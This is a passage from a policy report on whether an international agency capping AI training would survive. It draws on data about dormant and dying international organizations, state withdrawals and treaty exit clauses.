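Sources classify some organizations inconsistently. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts the League of Nations as dead, while the Correlates of War data list it as replaced. The current version of those data lists the Organization for European Economic Cooperation, which became today's OECD in 1961, as dead, but an earlier version lists it as replaced. The current version also lists Euratom, Europe's nuclear energy community, as dead since 1992, although it still inspects nuclear sites.

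The ten-year rule for disuse is also far too long for an AI agency. A body could do nothing for nine years and still count as alive, but a state with enough chips could finish a forbidden training run within weeks. Neither definition covers whether inspections continue during the handover to a successor, which would matter most in a succession. These data would not distinguish an overnight transfer from one with a six-month gap.

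### Organizations that exist but do little

A count of closures misses organizations that have stopped working without closing. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to measure how common these are among 70 organizations that promote free trade between their members. About 52% were alive, nearly 38% were zombies and about 10% were dead.

Gray first looked up each organization in the *Yearbook of International Organizations* and counted it as dead in any year when the yearbook did not list it or listed it as inactive. For the rest, she compared trade among the members with the prediction of a gravity model, which estimates trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between their capitals, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. If the members traded less with each other than predicted, she counted the organization as a zombie.

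Suppose the model predicts $10 billion of trade among the members. If the members hold their meetings and trade $8 billion, the organization counts as a zombie that year, but if they trade $11 billion, it counts as alive.

This test is rough, because trade can fall short of the prediction or exceed it for reasons unrelated to the organization. It also misses useful work in other fields. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, achieved little on trade but became an important peacekeeping organization. The 38% figure is therefore an estimate for trade bodies by this one measure, not an estimate of the chance that an AI inspectorate would become a zombie.

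Gray's explanation may apply to AI institutions better than her percentage does. She argues that an organization stays active if its officials can carry out policy without constant political interference and if it can attract good staff. She measures the ability to attract staff partly by the appeal of the headquarters city, and reports that the data support both parts of the theory. For example, the Caribbean Community's secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, had growing difficulty filling its senior posts as the city became poorer and more dangerous.

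An AI agency would compete for staff mainly with AI companies. An inspectorate that could not match their pay, or that posted its engineers somewhere they did not want to live, might become unable to inspect long before any member state withdrew.

Trade data don't help in judging most other organizations. Gray's *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), written for the United Nations University, proposes a more general method that tracks an organization's meetings and its activities, such as decisions, reports and monitoring, and compares both with the organization's recent past.

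| | Meetings fall | Meetings stay steady | Meetings rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activities fall** | Decline | Stagnation | Stagnation or transition |
| **Activities stay steady** | Stagnation | Life | Stagnation or transition |
| **Activities rise** | Change | Change | Life |

If both stay steady at a low level, that is stagnation too. Comparing each organization with its own past avoids holding a small technical bureau to the standard of the World Bank. Gray warns that the categories do not measure effectiveness, since a busy organization may achieve little. The categories also allow for recovery. The Organization for European Economic Cooperation had lost much of its purpose by the late 1950s, but its members kept meeting and used those meetings to negotiate its conversion into the OECD.

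Comparing an inspectorate's activity with its own past can be misleading. Suppose an agency carries out 400 inspections a year at 200 data centres, visiting each twice. If the number of data centres grows to 2,000 and the agency still makes 400 visits a year, the method would classify it as alive because its activity is steady, even though it now reaches each site only once every five years. Members of an AI agency would do better to track the share of known chips that inspectors have checked recently.

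### A small, young AI security body

An agency created by five powers to cap AI training would be new, have few members and deal with security. Each of these traits tends to be associated with a higher risk of organizational death in at least some of the studies. The agency would probably also need well over 50 staff, which is associated with a much lower risk. Multiplying the hazard ratios together would not give a reliable estimate of its overall risk, because they come from different samples and few organizations in either sample resemble such an agency.

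Of all international organizations, 20% died within twenty years, which is a reasonable starting estimate for an AI agency. One might guess a somewhat higher figure for a small security body, and a higher one still if AI upset the balance of power. The historical shocks were wars, depressions and the collapse of empires, and a sudden lead in AI might have a similar effect. In that case, the agency would be most likely to fail when its members most needed it.

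Another difficulty is that an international organization is defined as having at least three members. If the agency had five members, it could lose two and still qualify, but if it had only three, it would stop qualifying if one left. A body set up by the United States and China alone would never qualify, so none of these death rates would apply to it, although those two countries matter most for a cap.

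Security bodies seldom have successors, so founders should not assume that another organization would take over the inspections if the institution closed. They could name a successor in the agreement, or at least say who would keep the inspection records.

### An inspectorate that no longer inspects

None of the studies compares an inspectorate that still exists but has stopped working with one that has closed. The conclusions below are inferences from their findings and from the timing model in the previous section.

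An AI agency could stop inspecting without anyone deciding that it should. A member might refuse visas to inspectors, or delay its dues until the agency had to cut visits. Gray describes a similar decline in organizations whose members stop paying and send more junior delegates to meetings. The agency might still hold its annual conference and publish a report, so governments that weren't watching closely would think the system was working.

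When an agency closes openly, every member knows the date and can start to respond. With the earlier figures of ten months for the others' response and one month for a breakout, a state that starts forbidden training on the day of closure gets a lead of at most nine months. If inspections have quietly lapsed and nobody notices the training for a year, the lead is 10 + 12 − 1 = 21 months, and states that kept to the cap would suffer most.

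A zombie agency may not always be worse than a closed one. Governments might notice the training anyway, through sources such as satellite images and records of chip sales. Closure can also set off a race, because every member then knows that its rivals are no longer bound by the agency's rules. A dormant agency also keeps its legal authority and records, which Gray counts among the possible benefits of dormancy. Restarting it could take weeks, while a new treaty might take years.

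The danger is greatest when members do not know that inspections have stopped. If they all know, a dormant agency may well be better than none. The founding agreement could require the agency to publish each month how many inspections were due at each member's sites and how many it completed. It could also formally allow the other members to begin their response once a shortfall has lasted long enough, without proving that anyone cheated.

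## Statistical studies of members that leave

The studies of closures did not closely examine whether departing members contributed to the closures. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have compiled the main dataset on departures, largely from news reports supplemented by archives. It covers 534 international organizations and 198 countries from 1914 to 2022, and contains 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions.

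It includes only international organizations in the strict sense. This leaves out informal groups, such as the G7, and treaties without a headquarters, such as the New START nuclear arms treaty, as they explain on the political science site Good Authority.

### Why states leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, writing on Good Authority, count two-thirds of withdrawals as attempts to negotiate some change. In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), they argue that a dissatisfied government usually first tries what Hirschman called voice, which means voting, arguing and making deals inside the organization. If that fails, it may leave or threaten to, so that the other members have to consider carrying on without it.

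A government is more likely to leave if its policy preferences have moved away from those of the other members, since it then has more complaints and fewer allies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) write in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a brief for the United Nations University, that losing power relative to other states also makes withdrawal more likely. A declining state expects to have less influence later, so it pushes for change now, while a rising state has reason to wait.

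In the race models, the concern is a state that expects to win. The bargaining account suggests also watching a state whose lead in AI is shrinking, because its threat to leave gives it the most leverage while other states still fear what it could build.

Some states leave for financial reasons. Canada left three organizations in the early 2010s, including the UN's tourism body, after passing an austerity budget. The Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003, when it was short of foreign currency and owed $550,000 a year in contributions, and later rejoined.

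Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between withdrawal and either populism or nationalism. Many nationalist governments complain about international organizations but stay in them. Domestic politics still matters in individual cases, since some politicians win votes by promising to leave.

The evidence conflicts on whether organizations with strong powers lose more members, which would be useful to know for an AI inspectorate. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no such pattern, and neither do Dijkstra and Ghassim, but Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild find more withdrawals from organizations with greater authority. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) mention the other two studies in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* Even a firm answer would apply only loosely to an AI inspectorate, because few organizations have limited anything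 as valuable to their members as advanced AI might be.

### How often states leave, and how often they only threaten to

Worldwide, states have made an average of three or four withdrawals a year from international organizations, with no upward trend up to 2022. Only 90 of the 534 organizations studied, or 17%, had lost a member through withdrawal. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas know of no organization that refused to let a member leave, even where the treaty had no exit clause.

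In the 2024 study's data, at least one member announced its withdrawal in 1.4% of organization-years (an organization-year is one organization observed for one year). As a rough base rate, this gives a new body about a 13% chance of receiving at least one notice in its first ten years. An AI agency's chance could well be higher, because withdrawals cluster in periods of upheaval. The Axis powers and others left organizations in the late 1930s, as did Eastern European states around 1950 and several states after the Iranian Revolution in 1979.

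Threats to withdraw are much more common than withdrawals. By some estimates, governments do not carry out about 90% of them. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. It won lower costs, particularly relative to China, and rescinded its notice before the waiting period ended.

The 90% figure is only partly reassuring for members of an AI agency, because they would not know in advance which threats were real. Preparing large training runs in response to every threat could start a race even when the threat was empty, but waiting would delay their response to a real one. With the earlier figures of four months' notice, a one-month breakout and a ten-month response, members that waited until the notice period ended to start responding would give the leaver a nine-month lead instead of five.

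Preparing responses that are easy to reverse would help. Members could, for example, draw up plans to cut off a member's chip supplies as soon as it threatened to leave, and hold back their own training runs until much later.

### Whether other members follow

Most withdrawals involve one state with one complaint, and the other members stay. The main exception is when an economically or politically powerful state leaves, which makes further exits more likely. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more states followed by 2017, including France, Belgium and New Zealand.

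When several countries leave an institution around the same time, it is hard to tell whether they are imitating one another or share a grievance. Canada and several other countries left the International Whaling Commission within a few years after it agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute these withdrawals to the moratorium itself rather than to any one country's example.

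A large member's departure does not always lead others to leave. The Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. It then cut staff and restructured, and those reforms persuaded Britain and Germany to stay. Members also watch how a departing country fares. Britain's difficult departure from the European Union increased support for integration in other member countries.

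That kind of deterrence might not work for an AI agreement. Brexit looked costly from the outside, but a state that left an agreement capping training and soon had a much better model would look successful. The remaining members would also have a competitive reason to follow, which members of the Industrial Development Organization largely lacked. The five years that exits took to spread there are therefore probably a poor guide to how much time an AI agreement would have.

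### What leaving costs, and who comes back

Joining an organization constrains a government, which helps others believe its promises. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) therefore argue in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* that leaving should damage a government's reputation. They find that after a country leaves, political-risk firms are more likely to downgrade it, other countries sign fewer treaties with it (as Schmidt also found), and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

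The last of these costs does not affect the United States or China, which have permanent seats. States that leave can also keep many benefits if other agreements provide them. For example, states that quit investment treaties have kept most of their legal protections because so many of these treaties overlap. A state leaving an AI agency might likewise keep its chip supply through a bilateral deal, unless the agency's members had already agreed not to make such deals.

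Many states eventually return. The 2024 study puts the share at 40%, while the 2026 brief says about half. The brief draws on data that run to 2022 instead of 2014, which may account for some of the difference. Either figure would be encouraging if states came back quickly, but the American record suggests otherwise. The 2024 study lists six organizations that the United States left and later rejoined:

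| Organization | Announced exit | Returned | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization | 1975 | 1980 | 5 |
| Interpol | 1950 | 1958 | 8 |
| International Coffee Organization | 1993 | 2005 | 12 |
| International Exhibitions Bureau | 2001 | 2017 | 16 |
| UNESCO | 1983 | 2003 | 20 |
| International Council for the Exploration of the Sea | 1919 | 1971 | 52 |

The median absence is 14 years and the shortest is five, but a member that leaves an AI agreement could complete a forbidden training run within months. An easy route back is still worth including in such an agreement, since a change of government might shorten the absence, but it would not restrict what the member does in its first year outside.

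### Does a withdrawal kill the organization?

The 2024 study tests this on 532 organizations between 1909 and 2014, 136 of which died. Organizations that merged or had a successor do not count as dead, as in the narrow definition above. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used Cox models to compare the risk of death in the year after a member announced its withdrawal with the risk in other years, adjusting for the organization's region, mandate, size and other features. The data on those features cover only 485 organizations.

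The coefficient for any withdrawal is 0.455, so the hazard ratio is e^0.455, or about 1.6. The standard error is 0.711, so the 95% interval runs from e^(0.455 − 1.96 × 0.711) to e^(0.455 + 1.96 × 0.711), or 0.4 to 6.4. The table repeats this calculation for other kinds of departure.

| In the previous year | Coefficient (standard error) | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member announced withdrawal | 0.455 (0.711) | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
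| Each additional member leaving | 0.264 (0.341) | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| Each further 10% of members leaving | 0.21 (0.27) | 1.2 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| A founding member announced withdrawal | 1.664 (0.669) | 5.3 | 1.4 to 20 |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude from the first row that an average withdrawal does not raise the risk that an organization dies. The estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion, because the interval includes both a risk six times as high and a risk less than half as high. This imprecision arises because deaths are rare, occurring in only 0.7% of organization-years. Members announced withdrawals in 252 organization-years. If withdrawal had no effect, one would expect about two deaths in the following years. Doubling the risk would add only about two more, which is hard to tell from chance.

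They also looked at longer-term and cumulative effects and reported mostly similar results. Simple counts are perhaps more informative. About 13% of withdrawals were from organizations that eventually died, and only 7% of the organizations that died had lost a member through formal withdrawal beforehand.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a conference paper on the same subject, argued that the risk does rise when a larger share of the members leaves. The 2024 estimates for group departures point the same way but are too imprecise to confirm it.

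The result for founding members is the only one in the table whose interval excludes 1. A founder's departure may damage an organization's legitimacy, or deprive it of people who remember what it was for. But there were only 74 withdrawals by founders, so the estimate probably rests on two or three deaths. It is also not statistically significant when measured from the date the withdrawal took effect rather than the date it was announced. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that by then the other members may have adapted to the loss.

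Founders may also leave because an organization is already failing. The International Tin Council tried to keep tin prices stable. After new technology reduced demand in the early 1980s, two founders, the United States and Brazil, declined to sign the renewed agreement in 1982. The council could not stop prices from collapsing in 1985, and it ceased to exist in 1990. It might well have failed even if both had signed.

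Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas excluded two very small organizations from their study because withdrawals had closed them almost by definition. One was CENTO, a Cold War alliance that ended in 1979 when Iran, Pakistan and Turkey left and only Britain remained. An AI agreement among the four or five states able to train the most capable models could end the same way. This may be the case that matters most for AI, and the hazard ratios in the table do not cover it.

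### When a powerful member leaves

The study reports a coefficient of −36.989 for withdrawals by economically powerful states. Taken literally, this means that losing a major member divides an organization's risk of death in the following year by about ten quadrillion. Coefficients this extreme typically appear when a group in the data had no deaths, because lowering the estimate then always improves the model's fit. The result probably means only that no organization in the sample died in the year after such an exit.

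The data include 100 withdrawals by powerful states. If 0.7% of organizations die each year and these withdrawals make no difference, there is about an even chance that no organization would die in the year after such a withdrawal. The coefficient is therefore not evidence that losing a powerful member protects an organization.

Of the 51 organizations that lost a powerful member, five (about 10%) eventually died, compared with 26% of all organizations in the study. None of the 12 organizations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011 died. This is decent evidence that organizations can survive such a loss, but it does not show that the loss helped them. An organization has to last for a while before anyone can leave it, and those with large economies as members may have been more durable from the start.

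"Powerful" is also defined broadly here, as any state in the top fifth by GDP or among the three largest economies in an organization. In a body that nearly every country has joined, that could be almost forty states. The departure of the thirtieth-largest economy is weak evidence of what would happen to an AI agency without the United States or China.

The five organizations that died may be more relevant than those that survived. Three were commodity organizations, such as the International Bauxite Association, which was founded by countries that produce bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. Australia, which produced 30% of the world's bauxite, announced its departure in 1991, and the association ended before the decade was over. Organizations that manage the supply of a commodity need the largest producers as members, since a large producer outside can sell as much as it likes while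 the members limit their sales. A cap on AI training has the same weakness. However, three cases are very few, and many governments were turning against managed commodity markets at the time anyway.

To explain why most organizations survived, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas sorted the departures of powerful members by whether the state returned and whether the organization reformed. States returned in 53 cases and stayed away in 55.

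| | State returned | State stayed away |
|---|---|---|
| **Organization reformed** | UNESCO, after the US exit announced in 1983 | UN Industrial Development Organization, after the US exit announced in 1995 |
| **Organization did not reform** | Food and Agriculture Organization, after South Africa's exit in the 1960s | International Bauxite Association, which died after Australia's exit |

South Africa came back in 1993 because apartheid was ending, not because of any change in the organization. The bottom right group is the most dangerous, although most organizations in it also survived.

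In a further test, organizations had a lower risk of death after withdrawals that ended in the state's return, and a somewhat higher risk after those that did not. Part of this difference arises because a state cannot return to an organization that no longer exists.

*Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organizations, finds that institutional change following threats and exits often strengthens the organization. An AI agency would have to be careful about which reforms it offered. UNESCO could trim its budget to satisfy the United States and still do its work, but an AI agency that raised its training cap or inspected less often to win back a member might survive by abandoning its purpose.

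### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Recent withdrawals by the United States are a large new test of these findings. It announced its departure from the World Health Organization in January 2025 and from UNESCO that July. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to leave 66 more bodies, 31 of them in the UN system.

Only six of the 66 bodies are formal international organizations by the definition used in the dataset, according to Good Authority, and the United States belongs to about 90 such organizations. Still, before this it had left only 18 in its history, and never more than two in a year. Most of the other bodies are funds, forums, coalitions and offices. *Opting Out*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that UN-Water and UN-Oceans only coordinate the work of other bodies, so withdrawing from them just means no longer attending their meetings.

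The government kept its seat on the Security Council and its membership of NATO and the World Bank, where it has a great deal of power. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* lists the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a scientific body, among those it left. But it stayed in the International Atomic Energy Agency, so even an administration hostile to international bodies can tolerate an inspectorate. However, nuclear inspections mainly restrain countries without nuclear weapons, whereas a training cap would restrain American companies directly.

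The United States has saved little money by leaving international organizations. The Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support* counts 160 organizations that the country funded in 2023. It has since left 22 of them, including the World Health Organization and UNESCO. Those 22 received $647 million in 2023, or 4% of the total. Without those two agencies, the share is below 1%.

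The US government cut much more by means other than withdrawal. The funds it committed to the ten largest recipients other than NATO fell from about $11.1 billion in fiscal year 2023 to $4.3 billion in 2025, a reduction about ten times what all 22 bodies received in 2023. A withdrawal clause with a long notice period would not have prevented this. The *ExitUS Dataset*, which counts more than formal withdrawals, finds over 160 cases since 1945 in which the United States withdrew its support from an international agreement or organization. An AI agency would therefore need rules for members that stop paying as well as for members that leave, and perhaps a reserve large enough to fund a year of inspections.

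Some announced exits have not yet taken effect. The United States formally leaves UNESCO on 31 December 2026. The United Nations' official notice *United States of America* (2026) records that the country gave notice of withdrawal from the UN climate convention on 27 February 2026 and will cease to be a party a year later. The United States left the Green Climate Fund much faster. Argus Media's *US exits UN climate change bodies, climate fund* (2026) reports that it gave up its seat on the fund's board in January, after cancelling about $4 billion in pledges the year before.

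In September the United States also gave notice that it would leave the Group of States against Corruption, which monitors whether its members meet European anti-corruption standards. Only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026).

The most relevant case for an inspectorate concerns withdrawal from a review rather than from membership. The UN Human Rights Council examines the record of every UN member, generally every four to five years. Keaten (2026) reported on 10 November, in *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN Human*, that the United States was about to become the first country to skip its review entirely. The council had already postponed the review by a year, hoping the United States would change its mind. Under the council's rules, a review cannot go ahead if the country sends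 nobody.

An AI agency with the same rule could not inspect a member that stayed away, even though that member had never withdrawn. The agency's founding agreement could instead treat a refused inspection like a notice of withdrawal.

Evidence on whether other countries are copying the United States is mixed. The French policy institute IDDRI noted that by January 2026 none had followed it out of the Paris climate agreement. However, ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026) reported in September that American pressure was leading more countries to leave that court, which the United States never joined. A powerful state can evidently cause exits even from an organization it does not belong to. An AI agency that included China but not the United States, or the reverse, might face similar pressure on its smaller members.

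It is too early to say whether any of the 66 bodies will close. CSIS expected all of them to continue, some with less money. That would fit the historical pattern, but many of these bodies do not count as international organizations in the survival data, so what happens to them will be only weak evidence for or against the results from that data.

### What survival leaves out

An organization can survive a withdrawal and still fail to prevent what its founders feared. When Japan, the country that most wanted to hunt whales, left the International Whaling Commission in 2019, the moratorium on commercial whaling no longer bound it. Yet the commission fared well by the standard of the 2024 study, because it continued with a more united membership.

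If an AI agency lost a major member in the same way, the remaining states might continue to meet, pay their dues and obey the cap while the state that left trained the models that the cap forbids. The survival data would still count the agency as surviving. Conversely, an agency could close without starting a race if its members kept the limits under another treaty.

Asked in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026) what they would change about their book, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas said they wished they had been able to examine how exits affect organizations' legitimacy and how organizations adapt.

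For AI, it also matters whether members that left resumed the activity the organization had limited, how soon they did so, and whether others joined in. The survival study measures none of this. The history of arms control is more informative on these questions, although many arms treaties are missing from the data because they have no secretariat.

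## Surveys of what treaties say about leaving

Many arms treaties are missing from the departure data, but their texts are public. Lawyers and political scientists have compared the withdrawal clauses in these and other treaties, and the general rules that apply when a treaty has none.

### If the agreement has no exit clause

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets general rules for leaving treaties. Article 54 lets a state leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty has no provision for ending or leaving it, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state withdrawing on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

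It is hard to predict whether an AI treaty would imply a right to withdraw. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) describes how the drafters of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties disagreed about when to infer one. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared a draft for the UN's International Law Commission in 1963, wanted to let states leave treaties that set up international organizations, but not disarmament treaties. Others opposed listing types of treaties this way, and Article 56 was the compromise. Under Waldock's approach, states could leave a "CERN for AI". An agency that caps training would also be an international organization, but its founding treaty would resemble a disarmament treaty, so a departing state and the remaining members could both cite him.

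Past disputes have not settled whether a state can leave a treaty that has no exit clause. The Soviet Union and eight Eastern European states left the World Health Organization around 1950, although its constitution had no such clause. They later returned, accepted that they had only stopped taking part for a while, and paid some of the dues they had missed. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. The treaty's expert committee concluded that no state could leave it, and the Secretary-General said that all the other parties would have to agree. North Korea apparently gave in, and in 2000 it sent the committee an overdue report. Both disputes lasted years, far longer than a forbidden training run would take.

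Members also could not rely on the Vienna Convention's twelve months' notice. The United States never ratified the convention, and Helfer calls it an open question whether these rules also bind states as customary law. When the United States left a protocol on consular disputes in 2005, it apparently treated its withdrawal as immediate.

A state might instead argue that circumstances have changed. Article 62 allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. Finke thinks the most likely case for AI is an outsider that gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the founders would almost certainly discuss that danger while negotiating, so they could hardly call it unforeseen later. The International Court of Justice read the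 rule strictly in 1997, when it rejected Hungary's argument that new environmental knowledge justified ending a treaty on Danube dams. It found that such developments were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty allowed the parties to adjust to them. A court would probably reach the same conclusion about an AI treaty with regular reviews of its training cap.

Members would still have a remedy if one of them cheated. If one state's serious breach radically changes the position of every party, any other party may suspend the treaty under Article 60. Secret training above the cap would plausibly be such a breach.

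Under Article 70, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it, but this does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that arose from carrying it out before the exit. The state would still owe unpaid dues and be responsible for past breaches. It would presumably keep any chips it had lawfully received as a member, but its duties to admit inspectors, respect the cap and keep shared model weights secret would lapse. The default rules therefore favour the leaving state on most of what matters in an AI race.

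Some other defaults would be more useful to the remaining members. Under Article 44, a state may normally leave only the whole treaty, so a member could not drop the training cap and keep its share of the compute. Under Article 55, the treaty continues for the other parties even if few remain. Treaties that cannot take effect without certain states may be an exception. Helfer cites a legal commentary that assumes such a treaty ends if one of those states withdraws. If an AI treaty required both American and Chinese ratification, either country might be able to end it for everyone by withdrawing.

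### What a random sample of treaties shows

Negotiators usually write an exit clause instead of relying on these defaults. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) found one in 60% of a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN Treaty Series, the collection of treaties that states register with the UN. Almost all of the human rights agreements had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not.

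*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) explains how the wider project chose and coded its agreements. Koremenos listed the treaties under the UN's subject headings for economics, the environment, human rights and security, and put each list in random order. She excluded some types, such as agreements that merely carry out another agreement and those too vague for anyone to observe compliance. At least two trained coders read each text independently, and on average they disagreed on about 4% of the questions. A separate group from the coders who recorded the exit clauses judged what problem the states had been trying to solve.

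Helfer points out in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that most agreements in the sample have only two parties. Withdrawal by either party to a two-party treaty ends the agreement. Helfer suspects, on anecdotal evidence only, that exit clauses are more common in treaties with many parties.

A later version of the sample contains more withdrawal clauses. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) reports them in 70% of agreements, and escape clauses in 19%. Thirteen agreements, about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no end date. Helfer writes in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019) that he knows of no international instrument that expressly prohibits withdrawal. A permanent AI treaty without an exit would therefore be unusual, and one that expressly banned withdrawal might be the first.

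The most common notice periods are twelve and six months. A four-month notice period is at the 28th percentile among the 86 agreements that Finke cites from the survey, so most of them require longer notice.

Koremenos and Nau also found that notice periods tend to be longer where a treaty addresses an enforcement problem, meaning that each state would gain by breaking the rules while the others keep them. For example, under a 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the strait between them, each country could have saved money by treating less of its wastewater.

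A government has a commitment problem when it wants to bind itself or its successors so that others will trust it. Mauritius had this problem in 1973, when it signed an investment treaty with France and needed to reassure investors that a future government would not seize their property. Treaties that address this problem tend to have longer waiting periods, during which a new member may not leave.

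A cap on AI training would have both problems. Members would be tempted to exceed it, and they would worry that an election or a change of leader elsewhere might bring in a government that wanted to race. The survey's pattern suggests that a treaty setting such a cap would have a long notice period and a waiting period.

### Ten exit clauses compared

The table compares ten treaties, most of them on weapons. The ABM Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against missiles, and START and New START limited the two sides' long-range nuclear weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty capped the battleships and aircraft carriers of five naval powers. "Supreme interests" means that a state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests.

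| Treaty and article | Duration | Grounds for leaving | Notice | Duties after exit named in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 (XXIII) | To the end of 1936, then until a party gives notice | None needed | 2 years; ends the treaty for all | All parties meet within a year |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 (XVI) | No end date | None needed; no notice in the first year | 1 year | None |
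| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 (X) | 25 years; made indefinite in 1995 | Supreme interests | 3 months | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 (XIII) | Unlimited | Supreme interests | 3 months | None |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 (XV) | Unlimited | Supreme interests | 6 months | None |
| START, 1991 (XVII) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Supreme interests | 6 months | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 (XVI) | Unlimited | Supreme interests | 90 days | Duties under other international law, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol |
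| New START, 2010 (XIV) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | Supreme interests | 3 months | None |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 (28) | No end date | None needed; no notice in the first 3 years | 1 year | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 (17) | Unlimited | Supreme interests | 12 months | All duties, for as long as the leaver is in an armed conflict |

Secondary lists of these clauses contain mistakes. Finke's, for example, gives the NPT's notice period as six months.

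Under the supreme-interests clause, the leaving state itself decides whether events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must describe those events in its notice, which most treaties outside arms control do not require. In an AI treaty, a rival's new model or a rumour of a secret data centre would probably be enough to justify leaving. Under the NPT and the biological and chemical weapons conventions, the state must also send the notice to the UN Security Council, which can then respond before the exit takes effect, although the United States and China could each veto a response aimed at them.

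Six of the seven treaties with this clause require only three to six months' notice. The seventh, the nuclear ban treaty, requires twelve months, and no state that has nuclear weapons has signed it. The short notice periods do not fit the survey's pattern, which would predict longer notice because arms control has a severe enforcement problem. Governments may worry more about being stuck in an arms treaty while a rival pulls ahead than about a rival's sudden exit.

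Short notice periods would be a poor model for an agreement that caps AI training. On the earlier figures, a party that withdraws gets a six-month lead if it gives three months' notice, and a three-month lead if it gives six.

The Washington Naval Treaty is a precedent for longer notice among great powers. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to give two years' notice, and none of them could end the treaty before the end of 1936. Battleships took years to build, so a two-year warning was useful. When one power's notice expired, the limits ended for all five, so no one had to keep to them while the departing power built more ships. The drawback was that a single government could end the treaty for everyone.

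Article XXI of the Washington treaty also called for a conference after eight years to consider possible technical and scientific developments. An AI treaty could include a similar review, though eight years would be far too long to wait for the first one. Article XXII allowed a party at war to suspend most of its duties under the treaty, which makes the treaty an exception to Rosendorff and Milner's observation that arms agreements mostly lack escape clauses.

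The Paris Agreement shows how a waiting period can be bypassed. No state could leave under the agreement's own terms until four years after it entered into force, because a state had to wait three years and then give one year's notice. But a state that leaves the older UN climate convention automatically leaves the Paris Agreement too, and the convention's waiting period had expired long before. If negotiators attached a strict AI cap to a looser framework treaty in the same way, a state could escape the cap's exit terms by leaving the framework.

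### What the clauses can and cannot show

Great powers have accepted two years' notice, a duty to explain why they are leaving, and a bar on leaving in the early years, so negotiators of an AI agreement could cite precedent for any of these terms. There is less precedent for ending an agreement because it has succeeded. Finke found no treaty in his survey that set out conditions for this. START and New START would each end early if a new arms agreement replaced them, but that condition does not depend on whether the danger has passed.

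States have never used most exit clauses, so it is hard to tell whether they work. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, from only 191 of 5,416 agreements. If no state has left a treaty, its exit clause may be well designed, but its members may also never have wanted to leave, or may have cheated instead. No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, yet the Soviet Union secretly broke it, as Boris Yeltsin later admitted.

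Negotiators also choose exit clauses to suit the trouble they expect, so if treaties with long notice periods lost more members, it might be because they dealt with harder problems. Even the basic claim that exit clauses attract members has had little testing. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock, 2020) treats it as a theory that still needs evidence.

### Assets the leaver acquired as a member

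None of the ten clauses in the table requires a leaver to return or destroy anything it obtained through membership. The NPT promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, but its withdrawal article does not mention equipment or material that a departing state has already received. The Chemical Weapons Convention's reminder that leavers still have other duties offers some protection, because older law already banned the use of chemical weapons, but no such law limits AI training.

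Some treaties in other fields have clauses that continue to bind a state after it leaves. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state that withdraws must still meet the financial and contractual obligations it took on as a party. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends. States have therefore accepted long duties that outlast membership, and an AI treaty could include one covering the chips and model weights that members received. Such duties do not necessarily stop states from leaving. Huikuri (2023) counts 176 unilateral terminations of bilateral investment treaties between 1995 and 2021, 75 of them by India.

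Investors can often enforce these duties themselves by taking the state to arbitration. An AI agency would have no comparable party to enforce them, and once its inspectors had left, it could not tell whether the former member had deleted a set of weights or moved the chips to a secret site. A duty to return chips or delete weights would therefore achieve little unless the departing state had to keep admitting inspectors, or had to return the chips and delete the weights before its withdrawal took effect. Even then, the state might keep a hidden copy of the weights.

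## Case studies of states that left arms agreements

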